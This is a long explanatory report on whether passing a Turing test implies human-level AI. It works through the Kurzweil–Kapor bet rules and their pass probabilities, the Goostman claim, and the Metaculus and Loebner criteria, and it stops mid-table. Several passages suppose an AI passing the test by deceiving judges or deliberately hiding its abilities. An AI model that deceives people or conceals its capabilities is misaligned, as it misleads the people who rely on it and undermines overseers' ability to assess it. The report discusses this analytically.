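# Turing-test milestones and their relation to human-level AI

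## What is a Turing test, and when does one AI milestone imply another?

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person while the machine tries to pass as a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 and called it the imitation game. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on it for decades, probably because a pass seems easier to date than the point at which machines become as capable as people. Some take a pass as a sign of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what people can do across the range of cognitive tasks. Others include a pass in their definition of human-level AI or use it as a proxy. For example, Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, has a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) titled *AGI When?* that resolves to the year in which a system capable of passing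 a demanding Turing test exists.

That substitution is safe only if any machine that can pass the test has human-level AI and any human-level AI can pass the test. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions, ideally by teleprinter, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, so he may lie about things like the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because the man can also claim to be the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

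Read literally, this means the machine impersonates a woman. Jack Copeland (2004), in an introduction to Turing's paper, thinks Turing didn't intend this, because a later passage makes the other player a man and Turing said in 1952 that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks the man–woman game is a baseline for scoring the machine. If interrogators misidentify the players in 40% of the games between a man and a woman, a machine that makes them do so in 40% of its own games plays as well as the man did. Copeland calls the real person in the machine's game the "foil", and this report uses the term "human foil".

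Turing proposed a game because he thought that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He also had a local reason to avoid relying on ordinary usage. He came to the paper from two seminar debates at Manchester University in late 1949, and Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that a standard dictionary of the time contrasted machines with beings that have life, consciousness and will. On that usage, machines could not think by definition. The game avoids the need to define the words. Typed answers hide the voice and the body, which Turing considered irrelevant, while the questions can cover almost any subject: his samples include a sonnet, an addition and a chess ending.

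Later writers added the claim that a machine that passes the test is an AGI, and that claim needs its own argument. The test's breadth makes it tempting to read a pass as proof of general ability, but Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, and he said on the radio in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking. The term AGI is much younger; *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* dates it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud.

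Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many people have since treated this as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of the judges. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and some people claimed that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* objects that the trial was very small and, more importantly, that the test's percentage and time limit are adjustable and Turing fixed them only for his prediction.

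The 70% figure would make a strange pass mark anyway. A judge choosing between a human and a machine would be right half the time by guessing, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell them apart, though not reliably. Turing also expected a harder version of the test to take much longer. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes the 1952 broadcast in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The 1950 figure probably stuck because it was convenient. Gonçalves counts four versions of the question in the paper and notes that promoters of practical contests took up the one with the 70% figure, the least underspecified of them.

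### What a test has to settle

Anyone who wants to run a Turing test has to make several choices that Turing left open or made differently on different occasions.

Turing tests differ in the number of parties. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a human and picks which one is human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single candidate and says "human" or "machine". Turing's 1950 game has three parties, but he compared it to an oral examination, which has two. A generous judge in a two-party test can call every candidate human, so the machine's score means little unless it is compared with the score of real people. In a three-party test the judge has to choose between the two, so a judge who guesses at random will pick the machine 50% of the time.

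Then there is length. Five minutes comes from the forecast; some later tests ask for two hours.

The choice of judges is more contentious. Turing wanted them to be "average" and not expert about machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) suggests that he expected experts to explain away any intelligence whose workings they could predict. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) interprets the "average interrogator" statistically, as the mean of many judges' verdicts rather than a single person. If that is right, a machine can never pass on the basis of one conversation. Judges' aims also differ between tests. In an adversarial test they do their best to expose the machine, whereas in other tests they may just chat and then guess.

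The human foils deserve as much attention but seldom get it. In Turing's version, the foil tries to help the judge, but a bored volunteer who types "lol idk" gives the judge little to go on, which makes it easier for the machine to pass. Paying foils for being recognised as human would change this, as would a prize for the most accurate judge.

How far builders may prepare a machine for the test is also unsettled. On the radio, Turing allowed the computer "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". But Gonçalves cites other remarks in which Turing opposed special coaching, and concludes that a machine prepared for the test is not a valid player and that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test.

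The last element is the pass rule, which sets how many verdicts count as a pass. The 1950 paper suggests that the machine should fool the interrogator as often as the man does when he plays against the woman. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC discussion that also included two colleagues, replaces the lone interrogator with a jury and requires the machine to fool a "considerable proportion" of it. A modern organiser might require 50% in a three-party test. One language model (a system trained on text to produce text) exceeded that level in a 2025 experiment, where judges picked it as the human in 73% of games. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor had to write their own detailed rules for their well-known bet on the test.

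"The Turing test" refers to a family of tests, some much harder than others, and much of the disagreement about whether machines can pass is over what counts as the test. In 2025 Gonçalves wrote that language models now enable machines to pass, while Kabbach argued that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their makers aim for correct and exceptional answers and the test rewards ordinary human mistakes. Kabbach allows that someone could train a model to make such mistakes.

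### What counts as human-level AI

The definition of human-level AI is no more settled than that of the Turing test. Some definitions require breadth of thought. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Others are based on economic value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Still others are lists of benchmarks. The strong AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems.

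Each kind requires further choices. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that "human" might mean the best person at a task, a random person or an average over humanity. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses abilities that well-educated individuals often have as its standard, and leaves out physical skill and economic know-how.

How a milestone is defined affects both whether current systems are judged to have reached it and when researchers expect it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. A single author did the scoring, but the general point hardly depends on the scores. Sarma, Bhatt and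 colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

"Passing implies human-level AI" is therefore a different claim for each pairing of a test with a definition. Passing a typed conversation test, for example, could hardly guarantee that a system can assemble the model car, whatever it may show about thought.

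### Entailment

Milestone A entails milestone B if any system that meets A must also meet B. Some entailments hold by definition. For example, any system that satisfies the strong AGI question can pass a two-hour Turing test, because passing that test is one of the question's criteria. But a system could pass the test without satisfying the question, for instance by failing the car task.

A single system that meets milestone A but not milestone B refutes the claim that A entails B. For example, a chatbot that passes a five-minute Turing test but cannot plan a week's work refutes the claim that passing that test entails human-level AI. It leaves open whether passing a two-hour test with hostile judges would entail human-level AI. It also doesn't test the converse claim, that human-level AI entails passing. Refuting that would require a human-level AI that cannot pass, perhaps because it is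 very bad at lying.

"Must" here covers only systems that somebody could actually build, since those are the ones relevant to forecasting. This is weaker than a claim about every possible world. Some of Turing's critics imagine a machine that passes the test without thinking because it stores a reply to every possible conversation. Copeland answers that this example shows only that the link between passing and thinking fails in some possible world, one where a machine could store and search an astronomically large table.

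### What entailment does to dates

Let T(A) be the date when the first system that meets A exists, and let T(B) be the same for B. If A entails B, the first system to meet A also meets B, so T(B) can be no later than T(A).

The same reasoning carries over to probabilities. Every possible future in which A has arrived by year t is a future in which B has arrived by year t. There may be further futures with B and without A. So for every t:

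P(B by t) ≥ P(A by t)

The rule also applies to medians, so the median date for B can be no later than the median date for A. If each milestone implies the other, the two forecasts must be identical.

Suppose a forecaster breaks the rule. She says that passing a two-hour adversarial test entails human-level AI, but she gives a 60% chance that some system will be able to pass by 2030 and only a 35% chance of human-level AI by then. Her forecasts imply at least a 25% chance (60 minus 35) that a machine will be able to pass by 2030 without human-level AI existing, which she said was impossible.

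Suppose someone believes that if a machine can pass the Turing test, human-level AI exists. She gives a 60% chance that such a machine will exist by 2030, but only a 35% chance that human-level AI will. A bettor could make money from her by selling her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the machine exists by 2030, and buying one from her for 35 cents that pays $1 if human-level AI exists by then. He starts 25 cents ahead. If the machine exists by then, he owes her $1, but by her own reasoning she also owes him $1. If it doesn't, he owes her nothing. To avoid the loss, she has to raise the 35%, lower the 60%, or stop believing that the first milestone implies the second.

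Her numbers would be consistent for someone who believed only the converse, that human-level AI entails passing the test, because passing should then be at least as likely as human-level AI by any given year. If B arrives before A, that is compatible with "A entails B" but does little to establish it, since unrelated inventions also arrive in some order. The rule applies only to one forecaster's probabilities at one time, so two groups answering separate questions can violate it even if no member contradicts herself.

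### Evidence, and the difference between able and announced

Passing a Turing test may be good evidence of human-level AI without entailing it. Suppose a forecaster gives some system a 10% chance of being human-level, and thinks it would pass with probability 90% if it were and 30% if it were not. After a pass, the forecaster should raise the 10% to 25% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27)), which still leaves human-level AI unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing's own proposal similarly. Success raises confidence by an amount that depends on the length of the games, the skill of the people and the number of runs, and later failures can lower it again. Such evidence doesn't determine which milestone comes first, so the same forecaster can consistently expect a pass many years before human-level AI.

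The date rule also concerns when a system with some ability exists, but many published questions require more than that. Metaculus's weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), also requires that the system be "tested, and publicly announced". The strong question can be satisfied by a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a committee's vote, and its date is when the system and its capabilities are first publicly described. Manifold's question, by contrast, is when a system "capable of passing" exists.

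Human-level AI may well entail the ability to pass a Turing test, but a pass can still be announced after human-level AI is. For example, a company might announce a human-level AI in March 2030 that could pass a two-hour test that day, but nobody organises one until 2031. A forecaster could predict the two announcements in that order without contradiction. To predict that the abilities themselves would arrive in that order, she would have to deny that human-level AI entails the ability to pass.

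## What did Kurzweil and Kapor agree would count as passing?

In the best-known bet on the Turing test, Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted in 2002 that no computer would pass by the end of 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side of the $20,000 bet. Kurzweil wins only if a computer actually takes the test and passes, so one that could pass but is never tested would not count.

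It was the first wager on Long Bets, a service that the Long Now Foundation runs for predictions that take years or decades to settle. Neither man can keep the money, because the stakes count as charitable donations from the day of the bet, as Wired explained when the service opened. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, as the beneficiary if he wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Until then the money is held in an investment fund, and half the growth is added to the stakes, so the charity may receive much more than $20,000. Long Bets allows only even odds and only a win or a loss, so the outcome depends heavily on how a pass is defined. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that he and Kapor took months to agree on a definition.

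### Why each man expected to win

Both men thought the test was very hard because the judge can ask about anything. Kurzweil's essay for the wager treats written language as able to reveal the full range of human thought. A competent judge can change subjects and probe anything a person knows, so a machine can't pass through fluent chatter alone. Kurzweil still held this view in 2024, when he wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a valid pass means an AI has mastered human language and commonsense reasoning.

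Kurzweil expected a machine to pass by 2029 because he thought researchers would reverse-engineer the brain. They would scan it in enough detail to work out what each region computes, then build machines that work the same way. These machines would learn much of what they know by reading scanned books.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) attacked both halves of this plan. He doubted that thinking consists only of the brain's information processing, since hormones regulate emotion and emotion shapes thought. People once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the computer metaphor too. He also recalled the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which were supposed to match human specialists but proved brittle outside narrow domains.

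Kapor's main argument was that a machine that learns from books would lack much of what people know from experience about their bodies, senses and feelings, because nobody has ever written it down. A smart judge determined to expose the machine would ask about exactly that. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, because he thought such feats relied on retained facts, but he thought it far less likely that one could impersonate a person.

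The last step in this argument is weak. A text chat can carry only what the participants put into words, so knowledge that nobody can express won't help the human foils either. Kapor can reply that a person draws on tacit knowledge to answer a question nobody has asked before, for instance about getting a wet sock off a sleeping child. That is a fair reply, but it makes the issue an empirical question of how often a machine trained on text gets such answers wrong and whether judges notice.

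Language models are much closer to the library-reading machine that Kapor dismissed than to a copy of the brain, yet judges in short games have picked one of them as the human more often than they picked the real person. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much of human experience people write down. The detailed brain scans Kurzweil envisioned turned out to be unnecessary, at least for getting this far. The short games don't show whether a model could fool a hostile judge who has two hours.

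### What the rules require

Kurzweil (2002) published the agreed rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. According to their preamble, a computer that judges cannot "reliably unmask" has demonstrated human-level intelligence. The bet therefore assumes that passing implies human-level AI, and the procedure does not test that assumption. Kapor could sign without believing it, because the winner depends only on whether a machine passes. In his essay, he wonders how a "provocative thought experiment" became a goal that people seriously pursue, but he argues that a machine won't pass, not that one might pass and still be stupid.

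A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or send a representative, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone who holds a middle position. The third member will probably decide any dispute between the two sides, although the committee has to devise its own procedure for breaking deadlocks.

The committee appoints three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know, personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for what the rules call a trial. A session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours.

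The human foils and the computer must all try to respond in as human a way as possible, and all of them may invent their life histories. Without that permission, a judge could expose an honest machine by asking where it went to school. The permission also somewhat weakens Kapor's argument, since the machine can give a believable account of a childhood without having had one. A foil who makes up a biography on the spot, however, may well seem less human than one who tells the truth.

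In his essay, Kapor assumes a smart judge who is determined to expose the machine, but the rules only require the committee to use its best judgment in appointing three judges. The committee could choose researchers who know how language models tend to fail, or three patient members of the public, and the test would be very different in each case.

The rules define who counts as human in more detail. Judges, foils and committee members must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or "the use of an external computer". In 2002 this probably looked like a precaution against cyborgs. Taken literally, it might now disqualify most candidates for judge. Kurzweil told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025 that almost everyone there had a smartphone that extends the brain (the talk is in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*). A sensible committee would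 read the definition as a ban on outside help during the interviews.

### The arithmetic of a pass

The computer must meet two conditions to pass. After the interviews, each judge labels each candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

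Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability p. The chance that all three do so is p³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance of meeting the first condition:

3p² − 2p³

This comes to 50% at p = 0.5 and about 90% at p = 0.8. Using a majority of three therefore exaggerates any advantage the machine has. It also exaggerates any weakness, since a machine that fools each judge 30% of the time passes only about 22% of the time. Real judges won't be fully independent, because all three talk to the same machine and may notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, the chance of passing would be p.

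The ranking guards against generous judges by forcing them to compare the candidates. To meet the second condition, the machine must place in the top two of four. A machine that judges could not tell from the foils would do so half the time if there were no ties. Ties between medians count in its favour, so if each judge ranks the four at random, its chance rises to exactly 9/16, or about 56%.

That may also be its chance of passing the whole trial. Suppose the judges know that exactly one candidate is a machine, and each gives that label to the candidate they rank lowest. If the computer fails the first condition, at least two judges have ranked it last, so its median rank is 1. No foil can also have a median of 1, so the computer fails the second condition too. Meeting the second condition therefore guarantees meeting the first, and a perfect imitator passes a trial about 56% of the time.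 If judges use the "machine" label more freely, its chances are lower.

Because there are only three foils, a single weak one makes the ranking condition easier to meet. If one foil is so wooden that every judge ranks them last, the computer needs to match only one of the other two, and a perfect imitator's chance of meeting the condition rises to at least two in three.

A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must pass, which is the largest gap in the rules. The table shows how much this number matters in a session of three, assuming the trials are independent.

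| Chance of passing one trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 56% (perfect imitator) | 92% | 59% | 18% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

A machine that usually fails the test would still probably win the bet if one pass were enough, whereas a machine that nobody can tell from a person would probably lose if it had to pass every time. The literal wording seems to favour Kurzweil, because it defines a pass by three judges' verdicts after one set of interviews and doesn't mention a total for the session. But the committee writes the detailed procedures, and Kapor's representative would surely object to that reading.

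There may also be several sessions. Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call one and choose the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it, and the foundation does not have to hold more than two of these early sessions. Two early sessions and the final one would include nine trials in total. A machine with a 10% chance of passing each trial would have about a 61% chance of passing at least one.

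### The clause about Turing's intent

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. Changes are allowed only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if they conflict with "Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine". They could probably add the missing pass count on grounds of fairness.

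The last ground is stranger because it credits Turing with an aim he never stated in those terms, and it lets people correct the test by reference to what the test is supposed to measure. If a chatbot passed after two hours of conversation with every judge but couldn't plan a week's work, Kapor could argue that the rules had failed to detect human-level intelligence and needed tightening. If Kurzweil agreed, the bet would no longer rely on the assumption in its preamble. If he refused, the rules would stand, because a change requires both men's agreement while both are available.

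Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote a study of language models in much shorter versions of the test, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than raw brainpower. Anyone who agrees has a reason to invoke the clause, though it isn't obvious what rule would fix the problem. Longer interviews would make the imitation harder, but judges would still be looking for the same thing.

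The clause could also help Kurzweil. He expects that a machine will have to hide much of its ability in order to pass, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human. He concludes that AI at the level of the Turing test will far exceed the best humans in most fields. This is a forecast about the order in which machines will acquire abilities, and the rules don't require it. The committee chooses the three foils the computer is compared with, and they needn't excel at anything. But if the forecast is right, a machine might fail only because it was too capable or too honest to imitate a human, and Kurzweil could then say that the rules had missed Turing's purpose.

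### Eugene Goostman

The first public claim that might have ended the bet came in June 2014, and Kurzweil rejected it. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot created by Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a competition at the Royal Society in London. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The organisers announced in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the test for the first time. Kevin Warwick, a professor at Reading, stressed that nobody had restricted the topics of conversation.

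Computer scientists, including Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, quickly objected. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argued that passing requires judges to do no better than chance, and these judges had clearly done better.

Kurzweil was meanwhile receiving congratulations from around the world. Accepting them would have suited him, but he called them premature. He argued that presenting the program as a child who speaks English as a second language effectively restricts the conversation, because it excuses ignorance and bad grammar, and that five minutes is short enough for naïve judges to be fooled. He then talked to the program himself. It could add two and two, but when he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he put in two and added two more, it replied that it had forgotten the number. It repeated that sentence word for word in response to a later question about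 marbles. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

The bet's arithmetic gives a similar answer. A program that fools a third of the judges (p = 1/3) would meet the first condition about 26% of the time, assuming judges are as easy to fool in two hours as in five minutes. Going by Kurzweil's transcript, they would have been harder to fool in two hours.

Kapor agreed that nothing had changed. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the event was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Because Kurzweil and Kapor had opposite interests in the outcome, their agreement is fairly good evidence that their rules are clear about easy cases, but it is little evidence that the rules are clear about close ones.

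### Where the bet stands

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil repeats his forecast that a machine will pass by 2029 and describes the bet's rules as much more difficult than other versions of the test. In the Barcelona talk, he said that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2029. Kapor appears to have said little about the bet in public since 2014.

Over the years Kurzweil has used passing the Turing test and reaching human-level AI almost interchangeably. In 2014 he said that AI experts at a Stanford conference had responded to his 1999 forecast by predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test in hundreds of years, if ever. When he retold the story in 2025, he said most of them had expected AGI in about a hundred years. Anyone who thinks the two milestones are equivalent can switch between them without noticing.

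But Kurzweil's current definition of human-level AI requires much more than the bet does. In an October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, he accepted that "human-level" does not mean typical of one human, and said AI would equal or surpass any human at anything. ZME Science quotes him as equating human-level intelligence with the ability of "the most skilled humans in a particular domain", which he expects in most respects by 2029, with perhaps a few years' delay in some areas. On that definition, a computer could win him the bet before AI fully reaches human level, even though under his 2002 preamble that computer would already count as having human-level intelligence.

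There seems to be no public record of anyone calling or holding an official session, and Long Bets still lists the wager as undecided. Published experiments can't settle it because none used the committee, judges and two-hour interviews that the rules prescribe. Forecasters nevertheless lean towards Kurzweil, and Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) has stood at 85%. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* will resolve when the Long Now Foundation names a winner.

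In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* that he quoted in 2014, Kurzweil predicted that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk early claims that a machine had passed. He expected most people to agree that a machine had passed only long after the real threshold had been crossed.

The bet could also end without a test. One commenter on Manifold doubts that anybody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the rules demand, in which case Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the agreement. The same commenter suggests that Kurzweil might concede because no suitable machine exists, or that Kapor might concede because he has decided that AI is clever enough to pass, even if its makers have trained it to be honest. If Kapor conceded on those grounds, Kurzweil's charity would get the money even though no judge had mistaken a computer for a person.

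## What kind of Turing test do the Metaculus questions on AGI require?

The two best-known Metaculus questions on AGI each require a single system to meet four conditions, only one of which is a Turing test, whereas the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor depends on a Turing test alone. The weak AGI question uses the test from a chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize, while the strong AGI question describes its own two-hour test. A third Metaculus question requires only a Turing test, because its author tried to make the test hard enough to define AGI by itself.

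### The weak AGI question

Anthony's question opened in January 2020, and "weakly general" was added to its title later. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described it as a question about the "first AGI", but noted that its conditions were easier to meet than full human-level intelligence. The newer title suits the conditions better.

The conditions are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. It must score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. (In "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", a reader has to know that people thank those who help them to tell who "she" is.) Working from images of the exam pages, it must match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section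 of the SAT, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. It must also learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all this, so a developer can't combine a chatbot with a separate program that plays Atari. The Atari requirement is the only one that directly tests whether the system can learn an unfamiliar task from limited experience.

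The question's text has also changed. A commenter on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) quoted a version that allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Few developers could have shown that they met this limit, since they train their models on much of the public web and rarely disclose exactly what they used. The question no longer includes the limit, so the milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the one people were forecasting in 2023.

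Another commenter in the same discussion, David Mathers, objected that none of the conditions matters much in itself. People care about AI that could automate labour or scientific research, but the question doesn't test their presumption that a system able to meet these conditions would be close to doing that.

### What the silver medal required

The American businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize around 1990 and put up some of the money. According to de Aenlle (2001), in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, a program would win the silver medal and $25,000 if it fooled half the judges in text conversations. For the gold medal and $100,000, it also had to sound and look like a person. No program ever won either medal, so each year the organisers gave a smaller award to the program the judges found most human.

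*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the 2018 finals, the last to use judges and human foils. Four judges, four bots and four foils took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge had a total of 25 minutes to exchange instant messages with one bot and one human and try to work out which was which. A judge who divided the time evenly would have spent about 12 minutes on the bot. All four judges together would have given each bot about 50 minutes, whereas Kurzweil's rules give the computer six hours in every trial.

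Now suppose a bot imitates people perfectly, so that each judge picks it as the human with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It misses the medal only if it fools nobody, which has a probability of 1/16, or exactly one judge, which has a probability of 4/16. Its chance of winning is therefore:

1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16

That is about 69%. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance, and it isn't clear how the organisers meant to allow for this.

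A mediocre bot also has a decent chance of winning under this rule. One that fools each judge 30% of the time would win about 35% of the time. If four such bots reached the final and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them won would be about 82%.

The word "reliably" in the weak AGI question rules out a lucky win like that, but it could also rule out a perfect imitator. If "reliably" means winning nine finals out of ten, a bot would have to fool each judge about 68% of the time, so judges would have to find it more human than the actual humans. Adding judges wouldn't help a perfect imitator, since its chance of fooling at least half of 100 judges would be only about 54%.

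The number of judges a program must convince is also uncertain. In *Who's there?*, one of the four judges at the 2014 finals wrote that it needed to convince three of them. That would cut the perfect imitator's chance from 11/16 to 5/16. A year later, the BBC's live coverage again gave the threshold as half the judges, but for the $100,000 prize. The weak AGI question refers to the medal without giving a number, so a close result could cause a dispute over which year's rules apply.

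The difficulty of the finals also depended on who took part. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls the judges experts and stresses that a judge who finds a weak point can aim every later question at it. But some panels were more mixed. According to de Aenlle, the 2001 judges included a cybernetics professor, a student who represented the non-technical public, and Loebner himself. The 2014 judges included James May, a television presenter.

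The human foils didn't always help the judges. In 2001, somebody told one foil that they were making mistakes and asked if they were feeling OK, and the foil replied "I need oil". The student judge wondered whether some of the humans were imitating computers to confuse her. The weak AGI question doesn't prevent foils from doing that.

The contest's preliminary round was much easier than the finals. In 2018 the bots answered 20 fixed questions, with no follow-ups. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, guesses that a suitably trained GPT-4 would have been indistinguishable from a person in that round. But it still calls the gap between chatbots of the time and the silver medal huge.

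### The strong AGI question

The strong AGI question sets out its own test rather than referring to a contest. In the text that Manifold reproduces, the system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send text, images and audio, as they would in an ordinary messaging app. Judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the humans, and to expose the machine. A judge could send a photograph of a kitchen and ask what looks wrong with it, or ask the candidate to hum a tune. In a text-only test, a judge can test sight and hearing only through descriptions.

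The question is much vaguer about everything else. It doesn't specify the number of judges or foils, require the judges to know anything about AI, or set a pass rule. The system must pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. Presumably one convincing pass would count as evidence that the system could pass again. But if the organisers required the system to fool half of a large panel, a perfect imitator would have only about an even chance in any one test, and its developers could try again after a failure.

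The other three conditions are more exact. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, counting only its first answer to each. As in the weak question, a single system must meet all the conditions, which here means, for example, that it can explain its reasoning on an exam question, or name the parts of the car and report its progress while it builds.

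The strong AGI question's conditions need only be achievable by "at least some humans", whereas the weak AGI question refers to a typical college-educated person. Very few people could average 90% across all the exam subjects. A system might therefore pass the Turing test and be human-level by a definition based on well-educated adults, but still not satisfy the strong AGI question.

The wording of the two questions doesn't guarantee that a system satisfying the strong one would also satisfy the weak one. The strong question includes no Atari game, so a system could meet all its conditions and still fail at Montezuma's Revenge, which the weak question includes. This may be unlikely in practice, but that is a prediction about which abilities occur together.

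### Barnett's "long, informed, adversarial" test

The forecaster Matthew Barnett thought a better Turing test could define AGI without additional conditions. He wrote the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) and recommended it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier one people had been citing.

Barnett defined a test as long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if all the judges and foils have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges do their best to expose the AI and the foils do their best to show that they are human. If the AI passes, the judges and foils have collectively failed. The organisers may use any medium that lets the participants communicate in natural language.

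To pass, the AI must get at least half of the judges to rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, 20% means one foil, so an individual judge counts in the AI's favour unless that judge rates it the least human of all six candidates. If the judge can't tell the candidates apart and ranks them at random, the probability of this is:

1 − 1/6 = 5/6

This rule is lenient. If ten judges each ranked the candidates at random, the AI would have about a 99.8% chance of passing, so a perfect imitator could pass reliably, unlike in a Loebner final. Even an AI with noticeable flaws could pass. If each judge identified it as the machine 45% of the time, nearly three times as often as by guessing, it would still pass more often than not.

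The number of foils makes some difference, and Barnett didn't specify it. With only one foil, the AI has to beat that foil, and its chance of passing with a judge who guesses falls to 1/2. Five is the most favourable number for the AI.

The test is hard almost entirely because of the people involved. Expert judges know which questions current systems handle badly, and expert foils know how to answer in ways those systems can't. According to Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test, which borrows from Barnett's question, such a test should in theory be extremely hard for an AI that lacks extensive knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, great skill at deception, or the ability to reason at least as well as people. If that is right, an AI that passed would have most of what people mean by human-level AI. It would also be very good at deception, which few definitions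 of human-level AI require.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a similar test to define AGI for its forecasts. Half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the foils, and the AI competes with a human from the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. If there were three foils and a judge ranked at random, that judge would count in the AI's favour with probability 3/4, so this rule is lenient too. Samotsvety acknowledged that the definition was imperfect, since judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable.

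### How the tests compare

The table sets the three Metaculus tests beside the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

| Test | Length | Judges | Media | Pass rule | Perfect imitator's chance |
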